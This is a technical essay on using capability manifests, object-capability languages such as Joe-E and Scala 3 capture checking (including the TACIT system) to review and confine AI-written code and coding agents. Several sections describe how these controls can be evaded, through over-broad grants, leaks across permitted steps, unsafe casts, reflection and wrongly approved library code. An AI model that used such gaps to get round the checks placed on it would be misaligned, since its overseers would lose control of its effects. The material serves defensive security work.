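# Capability manifests as the review surface for AI-generated code

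## What a capability manifest is, and why it might replace reading all the code

A capability manifest lists what a program may do to the world outside it: which files it may read or change, which servers it may contact, and which other programs it may start. Phone apps and browser extensions have carried similar lists for years. Now that AI systems write a growing share of new software, a person who must approve AI-written code could read the manifest, and any change to it, instead of every line of the code. This proposal would move the review surface (the part of a change that a person reads before approving it) from the code to the manifest.

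### More code than people can read

Programmers at most software companies submit their work as pull requests, sets of edits that a colleague reads and approves before they enter the shared codebase. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that this practice worked because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it.

That is no longer true where AI writes the code. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told the US securities regulator in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, a report for the news outlet Infobae, Montoro (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit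 or a whole set of changes, or give the share of generated code that ships without human edits. The 45-fold increase is therefore only a rough guide to how much more code there is to review, but it would have to be far too high for people to be able to read it all.

The best evidence on how this sort of volume affects review comes from one mid-sized software company, whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Volume had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had reached only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The company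 coped mostly by reducing human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from roughly 19% to roughly 84%.

Review time is harder to measure. He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Osmani relays a much larger figure from Faros AI, a vendor that sells products in this market. Across 22,000 developers, median review duration rose 441.5% as teams moved from low to high AI use. The 20% estimate compares pull requests waiting in the same queue, so it leaves out any backlog that delays them all equally. The Faros figure includes that backlog, along with anything else that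 changed in those teams. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that on public GitHub projects, pull requests from AI agents merged faster than human ones in every month of the study. But projects also reviewed a smaller share of the agents' pull requests (a gap that has been narrowing), so a quick merge may just mean that nobody reviewed the code.

Surveys of developers suggest that reviewers' attention has become scarce. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. In the same group, 47% said their reviews now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, and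 19% said this happened less often. Using AI to help with reviewing was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey of 203 users of coding agents, found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep pace with what agents produce.

The studies show that a good deal of code now ships without a person having read it closely, but they don't show that the software got worse. He and colleagues looked for a rise in reverted changes and follow-up fixes and found none, though they caution that both measures miss many defects and incidents. It is still an open question what, if anything, people should read in place of the code.

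*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that a second, independent AI agent do the reviewing, and that humans step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses an explicit risk threshold. Osmani agrees that reading every line is over, but worries about a closed loop in which models with overlapping blind spots confidently approve each other's work. He would keep people reviewing the changes where a mistake would do the most harm. Both approaches need a way to tell which changes are dangerous. A capability manifest is one candidate, and it is attractive because a machine can check much of it without judging whether the code looks right.

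### The invoice program

Suppose a small company asks an AI coding tool for a program that reads a folder of invoices, fetches the day's exchange rates from one server and writes one summary file. The tool produces six hundred lines of code, which call on several outside libraries. The manifest has three lines:

```
read     /finance/invoices/
connect  rates.example
write    /finance/summary.csv
```

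Each line names a capability, the power to perform a particular kind of action on a particular resource. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which presents a design for controlling coding agents, gives a definition that fits these lines well. A capability is a pair $(e, \varphi)$, where $e$ is a type of effect, such as writing, and $\varphi$ is a true-or-false test of the details of an attempted action. The capability covers the action if the action has effect type $e$ and its details pass $\varphi$. For the last line of the invoice manifest, $e$ is writing, and $\varphi(p)$ is true only when the path $p$ leads to `/finance/summary.csv`. A path can lead to a different file than its name suggests, because file systems allow symbolic links, which are entries that point to another file. The design therefore resolves links before it applies the test.

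An effect is anything code does beyond computing a return value. Opening a connection to `rates.example` is an effect, but multiplying an invoice total by an exchange rate is not. Code that has no effects and holds no capabilities is pure. *LACUNA* (2026), which describes a design for letting a model fill in pieces of a program, specifies that a pure function cannot read a file, open a network connection or print. If the currency-conversion part of the invoice program is pure, it can influence anything else only through the number it returns.

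A line in a manifest may be just a request. A grant is a capability that a person or host system has given the program, as when the company's server starts the invoice program with access to only the invoices folder.

Most programs run without any such limits. If the same six hundred lines are saved as an ordinary script and run from the bookkeeper's account, they can do whatever the bookkeeper can do, including reading the email, deleting the invoices and uploading the payroll folder to a stranger's server. Power that a program has because of the account it runs in is called ambient authority. The standard illustration is the card game Solitaire, from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save its state to a file. On the desktop systems they describe, it runs with all of its user's authority, so it could search the user's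 email for information to sell without breaking any of the operating system's rules. Ambient authority makes ordinary scripts laborious to review, because to rule out the payroll upload, the reviewer has to read all six hundred lines and the libraries too.

The remedy is the principle of least privilege: a program should hold only the capabilities that its task needs. Miller and Shapiro show how much turns on the way a program receives its inputs, with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user passes two names, as text. The `cp` program must then open the files itself, and since the user might have typed any names at all, it needs the power to open every file the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files first and passes the open files to `cat`, which needs nothing else. (On ordinary Unix `cat` still gets the user's full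 authority. It just has no use for it.)

Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read it without the permission. Suppose, similarly, that another job on the invoice program's server emails `/finance/summary.csv` to the whole staff every night. The invoice program would have no permission to send email, but it would have the authority to put any text into everyone's inbox. The three-line manifest lists only permissions, so it wouldn't show the nightly email. Miller and Shapiro say the classic statement of least privilege leaves unclear whether it means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

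### The agent's powers and the program's powers

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it finishes a task. It needs capabilities, such as file access, to do this work, and these can be broader or narrower than the ones its program needs when someone runs it. An agent with no network access can write a program that opens connections as soon as the company deploys it, and an agent with full access to a developer's laptop can write a pure function, which needs no access to files or the network.

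Much recent security work concerns the agent. *Authority Is Not a String* puts the capabilities in the software around the model, which checks each action the model proposes against them. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, treat an agent as an operating system treats an untrusted user, and report that several protections in four widely used personal-assistant agents failed in practice. A manifest for the finished program does not address these problems. As Wu and colleagues observe, a command that an agent runs can delete data, and a file it reads can expose secrets, with no trace in the resulting code. The invoice program could have an accurate manifest even if the agent had deleted a directory while writing it.

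A manifest used for review describes what a program will be able to do when it runs, regardless of who or what wrote it. In some systems, though, the program's capabilities are also those of the agent that wrote it. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, by Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), an agent acts by writing short programs, which the system checks and runs immediately. One of their scenarios is close to the invoice program. An agent compares a set of confidential contracts and writes a summary to one file, and the researchers set themselves the challenge of verifying, without reviewing the agent's code, that it performs the intended steps and no others.

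### The argument and its four conditions

A reviewer might read the manifest instead of the code because a program can act on the outside world only through its capabilities. The reviewer wants to know that approving the program will not lead to intolerable harm. If the reviewer knows all of the program's capabilities and can see that they can't be used to cause such harm, the reviewer can approve the program without knowing how it works inside.

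The reviewer reads three lines instead of six hundred, and the saving grows with each revision. If the agent rewrites all of the invoice-parsing code next month, the capability diff (the difference between the two versions' capabilities) may well be empty, leaving the reviewer nothing new to read. If the rewrite adds `connect files.example`, the reviewer sees that one line and can ask why a program that totals invoices needs a second server.

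The argument works only if the manifest meets four conditions. Let $C$ be the set of actions the program can take when it runs, $M$ the set its manifest covers, and $N$ the set its task needs.

- The manifest is complete if it lists every capability the program has, so that $C \subseteq M$.
- It is tight if it lists no more than the task needs, so that $M \subseteq N$.
- It is legible if a reader can judge it, which means working out what $M$ contains and what could follow from it.
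- It is sufficient if no sequence of actions within $M$ leads to a harm that the reader would not tolerate.

If the manifest is incomplete, the reviewer approves a program without knowing everything it can do. For example, a library might contact a server that the manifest omits, with nothing to stop it. A manifest written by hand by the code's author offers little protection against this. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of agent skills (add-on packages that extend what an agent can do), recommends that a marketplace or independent assessor derive a capability profile from the submitted files and tie it to the exact version inspected, though it concedes that the profile can still miss behaviour. Enforcement is stronger, because a compiler or runtime can refuse anything the manifest omits. Odersky and colleagues require what they call capability completeness, meaning that capabilities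 must regulate every safety-relevant effect except those the system can contain at runtime. Even then, the reader relies on a trusted base of compiler, runtime, libraries and wiring code, and a bug in any of these can make the manifest false without changing its text.

A manifest that is complete but not tight contains over-requests, which are capabilities that the task does not need or that are broader than it needs. If the first line of the invoice manifest read `/finance/` instead of `/finance/invoices/`, the payroll folder would be exposed to any bug in the program and to any attacker who planted code in one of its libraries. The reviewer would also have a worse list to judge, like an Android user whose flashlight app requests access to contacts. A loose manifest might still be harmless, but tightness matters because the reviewer has to find every unneeded capability tolerable too.

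A manifest can be accurate but still not legible if the reader cannot tell what it allows the code to do. It might run to two hundred lines, identify a server only by a numeric address, or contain an entry whose reach only a specialist would recognise. The reader may then approve it anyway, as developers often do with coding agents' approval prompts, and the approval is not evidence that the capabilities are acceptable.

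Finally, even when a manifest is complete, tight and easy to read, a program can do harm using only the capabilities it lists. The invoice program needs to read invoices and contact `rates.example`, so it could send customers' names and bank details to that server inside a request for exchange rates. Odersky and colleagues make the same point about agents that read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, with each step permitted, which is why the condition refers to sequences of actions. The program could also get the total wrong while using only capabilities it is supposed to have. An occasional error is tolerable if a bookkeeper checks the summary against the bank statement, but probably not if a company feeds it straight into a tax return.

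## Object-capability languages: code that can use only what it is handed

In most programming languages, it is hard to show that a manifest is complete, because any line of code can open a file or contact a server just by naming it. In an object-capability language, code starts with no access to the outside world and can use only what other code hands it. What a program receives at startup therefore limits everything it can do.

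### How code gets its powers

Programs in these languages consist of objects, which bundle data with operations (methods) that act on the data. Files and network connections are objects too. The basic rule is that code can use an object if and only if it holds a reference to it, which is a value that points to the object.

The rule would limit nothing if code could make up references. C++ allows this, as Miller and Shapiro point out, because a C++ program can convert an ordinary number into a pointer. Object-capability languages rule out such forgery, which leaves an object three ways to get a reference:

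- It creates a new object and receives the first reference to it.
- Its own creator gave it the reference at the moment of creation.
- Another object passes it the reference in a message. The sender must already hold references to both the recipient and the object it is passing on.

All new links therefore come from existing ones or, in Miller and Shapiro's phrase, "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects can never affect each other if no chain of references joins them and no third party can reach both. At any moment, code can affect only the objects it can reach by following references from its own variables. A reviewer can trace those references without knowing what the code does.

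The rule doesn't cover plain data. Code can use any number it can compute, whether it is 3 or someone's private encryption key. So the rule can keep code away from a network connection, but it can't stop code from guessing a password or sending any text it has over a connection it holds.

Of the two Unix copying commands, `cat` comes closer to the object-capability rule, because the shell hands it open files but gives `cp` only file names. An open file both identifies the file (designation) and gives the program the power to use it. Miller and Shapiro compare this to an ordinary function call, where the caller works out what its own names refer to and passes the things themselves. The caller therefore grants access to exactly what it designates. This also avoids the confused deputy problem, in which a program misapplies its own broad powers to a file named by a less powerful caller. Object-capability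 systems allow only the `cat` style.

A user can also grant a program access to a file by opening it. Miller's *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis from 2006, describes Polaris, a tool that ran ordinary Windows XP programs in accounts with almost no permissions of their own. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris gave Excel's account access to that one file. A manifest for Excel would not have to include access to the whole documents folder just because the user might open any file in it.

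### What Joe-E takes out of Java

Miller designed E, an object-capability language that grew out of a restricted version of Java. Mettler, Wagner and Close brought E's ideas back to Java in *Joe-E* (2010). Joe-E is a subset of Java with a verifier that rejects any source file that uses a forbidden feature. The standard Java compiler compiles the files that pass.

The restrictions exist largely to help the reviewer. *Language and Framework Support for Reviewably-Secure Software Systems*, a Berkeley dissertation that includes the Joe-E work, defines a system as reviewably secure if an experienced programmer with access to the source code can easily verify its security. This is a more modest goal than approving a program from its manifest alone, since the reviewer still reads some code, though the aim is to keep that amount small.

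Mettler and colleagues illustrate it with a log that other code can add to but not otherwise change. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```java
public final class Log {
    private final StringBuilder entries = new StringBuilder();

    public void write(String line) {
        entries.append(line);
    }
}
```

The text sits in a private field, and the class's only method adds to it. If the rest of the program is in Joe-E, a reviewer can read these few lines and be sure that no other code can alter or delete an entry. In ordinary Java the reviewer would have to read the whole program, because other code can bypass the class in several ways.

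Native methods are functions written in a language such as C. Java's protections do not apply to them, so one could overwrite the log's text directly in memory. Reflection, Java's facility for inspecting objects while a program runs, can ignore the `private` marking, so any code with a reference to the log could extract and erase the text. Joe-E bars programs from defining native methods and hides the part of reflection that ignores `private`, so code can access the log's text only through the class's public methods.

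Mutable global state is a different problem. A `static` field in Java belongs to a class rather than to any one object, so code can reach it without holding a reference. If a class keeps the log in a public static field, any code can write to the log, and a reviewer who wants to know where the entries come from has to read all the code. Two modules that share no references could also use such a field to pass each other data. Joe-E allows static fields only if their contents, and everything those contents refer to, can never change.

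Java's standard library is a major source of ambient authority. The expression `new File("/logs/app.txt")` turns a string into the power to read, overwrite or delete a file, so code that was never given the log object could still delete the log file. Joe-E's designers therefore "tamed" part of the library, their term for reviewing it and approving only the constructors, methods and fields that give callers no power they did not already have.

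Leaks through exceptions are harder to spot. An exception is an object that a failing method throws to whichever caller handles the failure. Suppose a method lends a helper its reference to the payroll file, and the helper fails and throws an exception containing that reference. If the method doesn't catch the exception, it reaches the method's own caller, which should never have had access to the file. Joe-E requires exceptions to be immutable (unchangeable all the way down), so they can't carry capabilities. It also stops code from running after an error such as exhausted memory, because an attacker could use up the memory on purpose while another object was halfway through an update.

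### Checking a property without reading the clients

Mettler and colleagues' second example, money in an online game, has a less obvious property to check. This version shortens theirs:

```java
public final class Currency { }

public final class Purse {
    private final Currency kind;
    private long held;

    public Purse(Currency c, long amount) { kind = c; held = amount; }
    public Purse(Purse other) { kind = other.kind; held = 0; }

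    public void takeFrom(Purse giver, long amount) {
        if (giver.kind != kind || amount < 0
                || amount > giver.held || held + amount < 0) {
            throw new IllegalArgumentException();
        }
        giver.held -= amount;
        held += amount;
    }
}
```

The reviewer wants to know that players can't create money in the game's currency. Let $T$ be the sum of the balances of all purses in that currency. The balances are private, so only the three pieces of code above can affect $T$. The first constructor adds `amount` to $T$, but the caller must supply the game's `Currency` object, so only code that holds this object can mint money. The second constructor makes an empty purse, which doesn't change $T$. The method `takeFrom` moves an amount $a$ between purses with balances $b_1$ and $b_2$, which doesn't change $T$ either, because $(b_1 - a) + (b_2 + a) = b_1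 + b_2$.

Even with a constant total, a player could take 100 coins out of an empty purse and throw away the purse with the debt. The test `amount > giver.held` prevents this. Players can also create their own `Currency` and mint a million coins in it, but the first test stops them from moving those coins into a purse of the game's currency. The other two tests guard against negative amounts and sums too large for Java's `long` type.

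The reviewer has now read two short classes. Even if the game has a hundred thousand lines of other code, some of it hostile, none of it affects whether this property holds. The argument assumes that two transfers never run at the same time, which is true in standard Joe-E because its programs are single-threaded.

Sometimes the reviewer doesn't even need to read the class. Mettler and colleagues consider a graphics program that downloads plug-ins for new image formats. Each plug-in must be an immutable object with one method, which takes an array of bytes and returns a bitmap. A malicious plug-in could return the wrong picture, but it couldn't send network packets, touch files or retain anything from one image to the next, because it never gets a reference that would let it. The method's signature (its argument and result types) serves as the security policy.

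### The invoice program, with its manifest as arguments

The invoice program could work the same way. A short piece of start-up code, in ordinary Java, creates the three capabilities and passes them to the program's main function:

```java
InvoiceReport.run(
    new ReadOnlyFolder(new File("/finance/invoices")),
    new SingleHost(network, "rates.example"),
    new WriteOnlyFile(new File("/finance/summary.csv")));
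```

The AI tool writes everything else, in Joe-E, beginning with the main function:

```java
public static void run(ReadOnlyFolder invoices, SingleHost rates,
                       WriteOnlyFile summary) {
    ImmutableArray<Invoice> bills = Parser.parse(invoices);
    RateTable today = RateClient.fetch(rates);
    summary.write(Totals.compute(bills, today));
}
```

The three arguments are the manifest, and they can't become inaccurate because the program gets its powers from them. If the tool writes `new File("/finance/payroll")` somewhere in its six hundred lines, the verifier rejects the code. If the next version needs a second server, `run` needs a fourth parameter, and the program won't compile until someone changes the start-up code to supply it, a change that serves as the capability diff.

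The body of `run` works as a more detailed manifest. Miller recommends that a program's start-up module do almost nothing except pass each part of the program its share of the powers, and `run` follows this advice. The parser, which might be an outside library, gets the invoices and the rate client gets the connection, but neither gets both. This keeps customers' bank details out of the requests for exchange rates, because the only code that talks to the server never receives the details and can't read them from a global variable.

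The result types also matter, because if a `RateTable` could hold a reference to the connection, the code in `Totals`, which sees the invoices, could send them out over the connection. Declaring `RateTable` immutable prevents this, and the verifier enforces the declaration. So the reviewer reads the start-up code, the body of `run` and a few type declarations. The program could still get the total wrong, and it could run forever, since Joe-E does not limit processor time or memory.

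`ReadOnlyFolder` is an example of attenuation, which means wrapping a broad capability in a narrower one. Java's `File` object for a folder lets its holder read, overwrite and delete everything inside. The wrapper keeps the `File` in a private field and offers a single method that reads a file by name. Someone has to review the wrapper, because a carelessly written one would accept the name `../payroll/june.csv` and read a file outside the folder. After that review, any number of programs can use it.

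Wrappers can also limit how long a capability lasts. Miller and Shapiro describe the caretaker, an object that forwards every message to a target until its owner turns it off. If a program receives the caretaker instead of the target, the owner can later withdraw the program's access.

Wrappers make references harder to interpret. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. The list would omit anyone who reached the object through a caretaker, so careful programmers, who use caretakers, would make it less informative. Following whole chains of references instead overstates what code can do. It would show that the invoice parser can reach a `File` that permits deletion, even though the wrapper between them never deletes anything. Mettler and colleagues start from this overestimate and refine it by reading the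 classes along the chain.

### What reviews of real systems found

All of this depends on the language, its approved library and the wrappers being correct. In 2002 David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that the company Combex built in E to stay safe even if the plug-in that draws web pages was malicious. Miller, who worked on the browser, writes that the reviewers found "many vulnerabilities", and describes it as a proof of concept, not yet a practical browser. According to Mettler and colleagues, one problem was E's taming, because the list of approved library methods included a number that broke the capability rules. With a fault like that, a plug-in whose arguments look harmless can gain more access through a library call.

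Java's file library can give code more access than it was handed. A reference to one folder should give access to that folder only, but the method `getParentFile()` returns the folder above, and calling it repeatedly leads to the whole disk. The constructor `File(dir, child)` normally opens a named file inside a folder that the caller already holds, but if `dir` is `null`, it treats `child` as a full path and can open any file. Joe-E excludes both and supplies a wrapper for the constructor that checks for `null`. Its designers checked each library method before approving it, but they concede that they may have approved an unsafe one, and they call this process, known as taming, a substantial weakness of their approach.

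Mettler and colleagues had a more encouraging experience with Waterken, a web server that runs applications that don't trust each other inside one Java process. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. The Java can break any of Joe-E's guarantees, so nearly a quarter of the code still needs a conventional review. For the rest, they report that tracing references let reviewers concentrate on a small fraction of the code at a time. They were assessing their own language, though, and don't list any flaws the review found.

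Waterken's storage design reduces the amount of code a reviewer must check. The server must save either all the changes from an event or none of them. Otherwise, in the money example, it could save a player's deposit without the matching withdrawal. The storage code could miss a change if an application kept a reference to a stored object and altered the object later. Ruling that out would once have meant reviewing all the code that used the storage. The designers instead required objects that cross the boundary to be immutable, and the verifier now rejects any code that could pass a mutable object across it.

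Krishnamurthy, Mettler and Wagner (2010) give the most detailed account of such a review in *Fine-Grained Privilege Separation for Web Applications*. They built a webmail program from eight components, mostly in Joe-E, and set out to show that an attacker without a user's password could neither read nor change that user's mail. They assumed the attacker might be working with the programmers who wrote the components. This assumption is useful for AI-written code because the reviewer then doesn't have to trust the model.

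To check that nobody could tamper with the mail, they first looked for code that could get a reference allowing changes to Alice's mailbox, and found only the start-up code and the component for deleting messages. They then read the login object, which returns a mailbox when given the right password and immediately disables itself, so that one session can never hold two users' mail. Finally, they read the few objects through which one user's session might influence another's, such as the one that sends mail. They didn't need to read most of the code for displaying and composing messages closely to check this property.

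Some of what Krishnamurthy and colleagues had to check had little to do with references. The account-creation code had to refuse unusual characters, because the mail system might otherwise treat two different user names as the same mailbox. The JavaScript that the program sends to the browser was outside Joe-E, so someone had to audit it by hand. They were also reviewing a small program they had designed for this purpose, and an outsider reviewing unfamiliar code would probably find it harder.

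### What it costs

The most immediate drawback is the restricted library. Joe-E's designers tamed only a small part of Java's library, though enough for useful programs. Taming more of it is slow and risky, for the reasons the DarpaBrowser review revealed. The AI tool's invoice program calls several outside libraries, and each would have to pass the verifier or be added to the trusted base.

Most existing code would not pass. Mettler and colleagues converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines, but they intended Joe-E for new programs and did not try to make conversion easy. A company can still limit an old program from the outside, as Polaris did with Excel, but Miller explains that this can't divide up the powers within the program. Excel's square-root function would have as much power over an open spreadsheet as any other part of Excel. JavaScript has had more work of this kind than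 most languages. Van Cutsem's *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* teaches the approach to developers, and the LavaMoat tool limits the powers of existing packages.

Programmers also have to pass capabilities through every call. If a function ten calls deep starts to need the network, each function between it and `run` must take the connection as a parameter and pass it on. Many Java programmers already do something similar, called dependency injection, to make their code easier to test. Miller reports that several people who learned the capability style kept using it even where security didn't matter, because it made their programs more modular, though this evidence is only anecdotal. The extra typing matters less when an AI tool does it, but the extra parameters still clutter the code a reviewer reads. Scala 3 tries to reduce this clutter by having the compiler track capabilities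 in types.

Capabilities also become harder to review in a large program. Drossopoulou and Noble observe in *The Need for Capability Policies* that code written with capabilities tends to concentrate on low-level mechanism at the expense of high-level policy. A reviewer can easily judge the invoice program's three arguments, but a banking system might hand out its powers in several hundred constructor calls, with no single place where a reviewer can read who is supposed to be able to move money.

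Mettler and colleagues consider training the greatest challenge, since few programmers know how to design software around capabilities. Where training everyone is impractical, they suggest having one expert design the modules and the interfaces between them, so that programmers with less training can write the non-critical modules and need only get their code past the verifier. The same division could work with an AI tool, with a person writing the start-up code, the body of `run` and the method signatures, and the tool writing the rest. The tool would need a person's approval to change anything the person wrote, since a new parameter in a signature can give the code a new power.

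## Capabilities tracked in types: Scala 3 and code written by AI agents

In Joe-E, a reviewer works out what code can do by tracing references from one object to the next. The programming language Scala 3 has an experimental feature, capture checking, in which the compiler does this tracing and records the result in types. A type is the compiler's description of a value, such as "number" or "function from text to text". Odersky and colleagues used capture checking to build TACIT, a system that runs code from AI agents without a person reading it first.

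### Reading a capture set

In this example, adapted from Scala's *Capture Checking Basics*, a function receives access to a disk and creates a logger that uses it:

```scala
def start(disk: FileSystem^) =
  val log: Logger^{disk} = Logger(disk)
  log.write("started")
```

The type `Logger^{disk}` describes a logger that can use `disk` and no other capability. The list in braces is the capture set. A type without `^`, such as plain `Logger`, is pure, so its values hold no capabilities. A bare `^`, as in `FileSystem^`, marks a value that may hold any capability.

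The compiler tracks a capability even when another object wraps it. A function that only calls `log.write` has the capture set `{log}`, but `log` holds `disk`, so the compiler treats `{log}` as covered by `{disk}`. In general, a set $C_2$ covers $C_1$ if, for every capability $c$ in $C_1$, either $c$ is in $C_2$ or $C_2$ covers the capture set of $c$'s type. (Another rule handles class fields.) When the function leaves the scope of `log`, the compiler changes the function's capture set to `{disk}`. In Joe-E, a list of direct references to an object would omit code that reaches it through a caretaker, but a capture set includes the underlying capability.

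A capture set is only an upper bound, though. A logger that adds lines to one file and a logger that wipes the disk would both have the type `Logger^{disk}`. As with Joe-E's wrappers, someone still has to read the `Logger` class to find out which it is.

Types also reduce the need to pass capabilities explicitly through every call. Scala can fill in some parameters automatically, and it can allow global capabilities, which Joe-E has to ban. If a function prints through the global object `Console.out`, its type is `() ->{Console.out} Unit`, so a reader can see that it uses this capability even though no caller passed it in. Methods are an exception, because the compiler counts the capabilities they use towards the object they belong to, so a reviewer has to check the object's declaration as well as the method's signature.

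### Why a file handle cannot escape its block

Programs often open a file, use it in one block of code and then close it. Scala's guide has an example much like this one:

```scala
def withFile[T](op: FileOutputStream^ => T): T =
  val file = FileOutputStream("log")
  val result = op(file)
  file.close()
  result

val later = withFile { f => () => f.write(0) }
```

The last line tries to keep the file. Its block doesn't write anything, but returns a function that would write to the file after `withFile` had closed it. The compiler rejects the line by the following steps:

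1. The parameter `f` has a `^` in its type, so it is a capability.
2. The returned function uses `f`, so its type is `() ->{f} Unit`.
3. The result of `withFile` has to have a type that makes sense where `later` is defined, outside the block.
4. No `f` exists out there, so no capture set there can include it, and the types don't match.

Storing the function in a variable outside the block fails for the same reason. A block may return an ordinary list whose items it logged while building the list, but the check rejects a lazy list, which would compute and log its items only when later code used them. A grant can therefore last for exactly one block, without a caretaker object to switch it off.

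### Functions that must be pure

The Joe-E version of the invoice program kept bank details out of the requests for exchange rates by never giving one part of the program both the invoices and the connection. With capture checking, a single piece of code can safely hold both, provided that the invoices arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
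```

The method `map` applies a function to the hidden value and returns the result, still wrapped. The thin arrow in `T -> U` stands for a pure function. (The thick arrow, `T => U`, allows a function that holds any capabilities.) Suppose `invoices` is a wrapped list, `today` is a table of exchange rates and `rates` is the connection:

```scala
val total  = invoices.map(bills => sum(bills, today))   // accepted
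val stolen = invoices.map(bills => rates.send(bills))   // rejected
```

The function that computes `total` uses only plain data. The one for `stolen` uses the `rates` connection, so its type is `List[Invoice] ->{rates} Unit`. The compiler rejects it before any code runs because the required type has a thin arrow, `->`, which allows no captured capabilities. The total is still wrapped, and the program can save it only through an operation that accepts wrapped data.

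A sandbox limits the files and servers a whole process can reach. Odersky and colleagues point out that it would miss this kind of leak because it permits each individual step.

Other languages can also guarantee purity through effect types, which record kinds of action instead of particular objects. In Haskell, a function that reads a file has a result type marked `IO`, and a function without the mark is normally pure. But `IO` covers everything from reading the clock to erasing a disk. Odersky and colleagues think Haskell could support their approach, but only with extra machinery in its types to represent access to particular resources. Flix, a newer language that runs on the Java virtual machine, writes a function's effects after its result type, as in `String \ IO`, and lets programmers define their own effects. Its signatures can therefore be more specific than those in ordinary Haskell,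 but an effect is still a kind of action. A reviewer might see that the invoice program uses the network, but not which server it contacts, unless somebody had defined an effect for that server.

### How TACIT runs an agent's code

Agents usually act by calling tools, such as one that reads a file or one that runs a command. An agent connected to TACIT writes a short Scala program instead. It submits the program through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so existing coding agents can use TACIT without modification. The server then compiles the program. If compilation fails, the agent gets the error message and can try again. Otherwise, the server runs the program and returns the output.

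A small library is the program's only way to reach files, other programs and the network. Each kind of access has a function that opens a block:

```scala
requestNetwork(Set("rates.example")) {
  httpGet("https://rates.example/today")
}
```

The compiler makes sure the network capability doesn't outlive the block, and the library checks at run time that the address belongs to a listed server. `requestFileSystem` and `requestExecPermission` do the same for a folder and a list of commands. Opening any of these blocks requires a capability, so a pure function can't open one.

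The agent writes the list of servers in that snippet, so the list is only a request. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's documentation from October 2026, describes settings that let a person set outer limits on folders, commands and servers. An action must then fall within both the agent's list and the person's. If nobody sets a limit on folders, the server confines the agent to its working directory. If nobody sets a limit on servers, however, only the list in the agent's own code applies.

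Wrapped data also stays hidden from the agent's model, which may run on another company's computers. When a program prints a wrapped value, the user can see the contents on a separate output, but the agent gets only asterisks. If the agent needs a summary of a secret document, it can pass the wrapped text to a second, trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary.

None of this affects tools outside TACIT. The *TACIT* documentation, which the Scala research group lampepfl published in March 2026, recommends turning off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web. An agent that kept them could read a secret file directly.

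### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala has features that let a programmer overrule the compiler, and any of them could make a capture set false. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in safe mode, a restricted form of the language. It has six restrictions, which Scala's *Safe Mode* explains along with the reasons for them:

- **No unchecked casts or pattern matches.** A cast makes the compiler treat a value as having a different type, so code could use one to pass off a function that uses the network as a pure function.
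- **Nothing from the module `caps.unsafe`.** This module holds deliberate exemptions, including one that lets an object keep a changeable variable that the compiler doesn't track.
- **No `@unchecked` annotations.** These switch off individual checks, which could let the same false types through.
- **No runtime reflection.** As in Java, reflection could call a method without the compiler seeing the call.
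- **Capture checking always on, including for changes to variables.** Otherwise a function with a pure type could still hold a capability, or copy a secret into a variable outside itself.
- **No global objects or functions unless they are safe too.** This stops code from opening a file through an ordinary library call, or printing a secret with the standard print function.

The last restriction serves the same purpose as taming in Joe-E and has the same weakness. The compiler contains a list of approved parts of the standard library, and the Scala developers expect the list to change with experience. Programmers can approve further code by marking it `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the restrictions and makes them responsible for checking it. Agents can't use the mark in their own code. Scala's documentation gives the example of a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message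 before sending it. If a programmer wrongly marks a function as safe, the mistake opens a security hole to every agent that can call the function.

Safe mode also leaves a gap because it doesn't track every possible exception. Almost any operation can fail, so tracking them all would be too cumbersome. An exception can't carry a capability out of a block, but the fact that one occurred, or the text of its message, can reveal something about the data. TACIT handles this at run time by catching exceptions and turning them into ordinary values, which it can then wrap.

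Safe mode is new and experimental. Scala 3.8.3 introduced it (Mazur, *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*), and the 3.8.4-RC1 release notes already list fixes to its checking (*github scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC1*). According to lampepfl's documentation from March 2026, TACIT searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns, with capture checking switched on, instead of using the compiler's safe mode. The same documentation reports the main safety results, so those probably depend on the pattern search. The October copy of the documentation lists the compiler's safe mode as on by default. Researchers have machine-checked proofs that the core of capture checking is sound, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs a separate argument.

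### What a person reads

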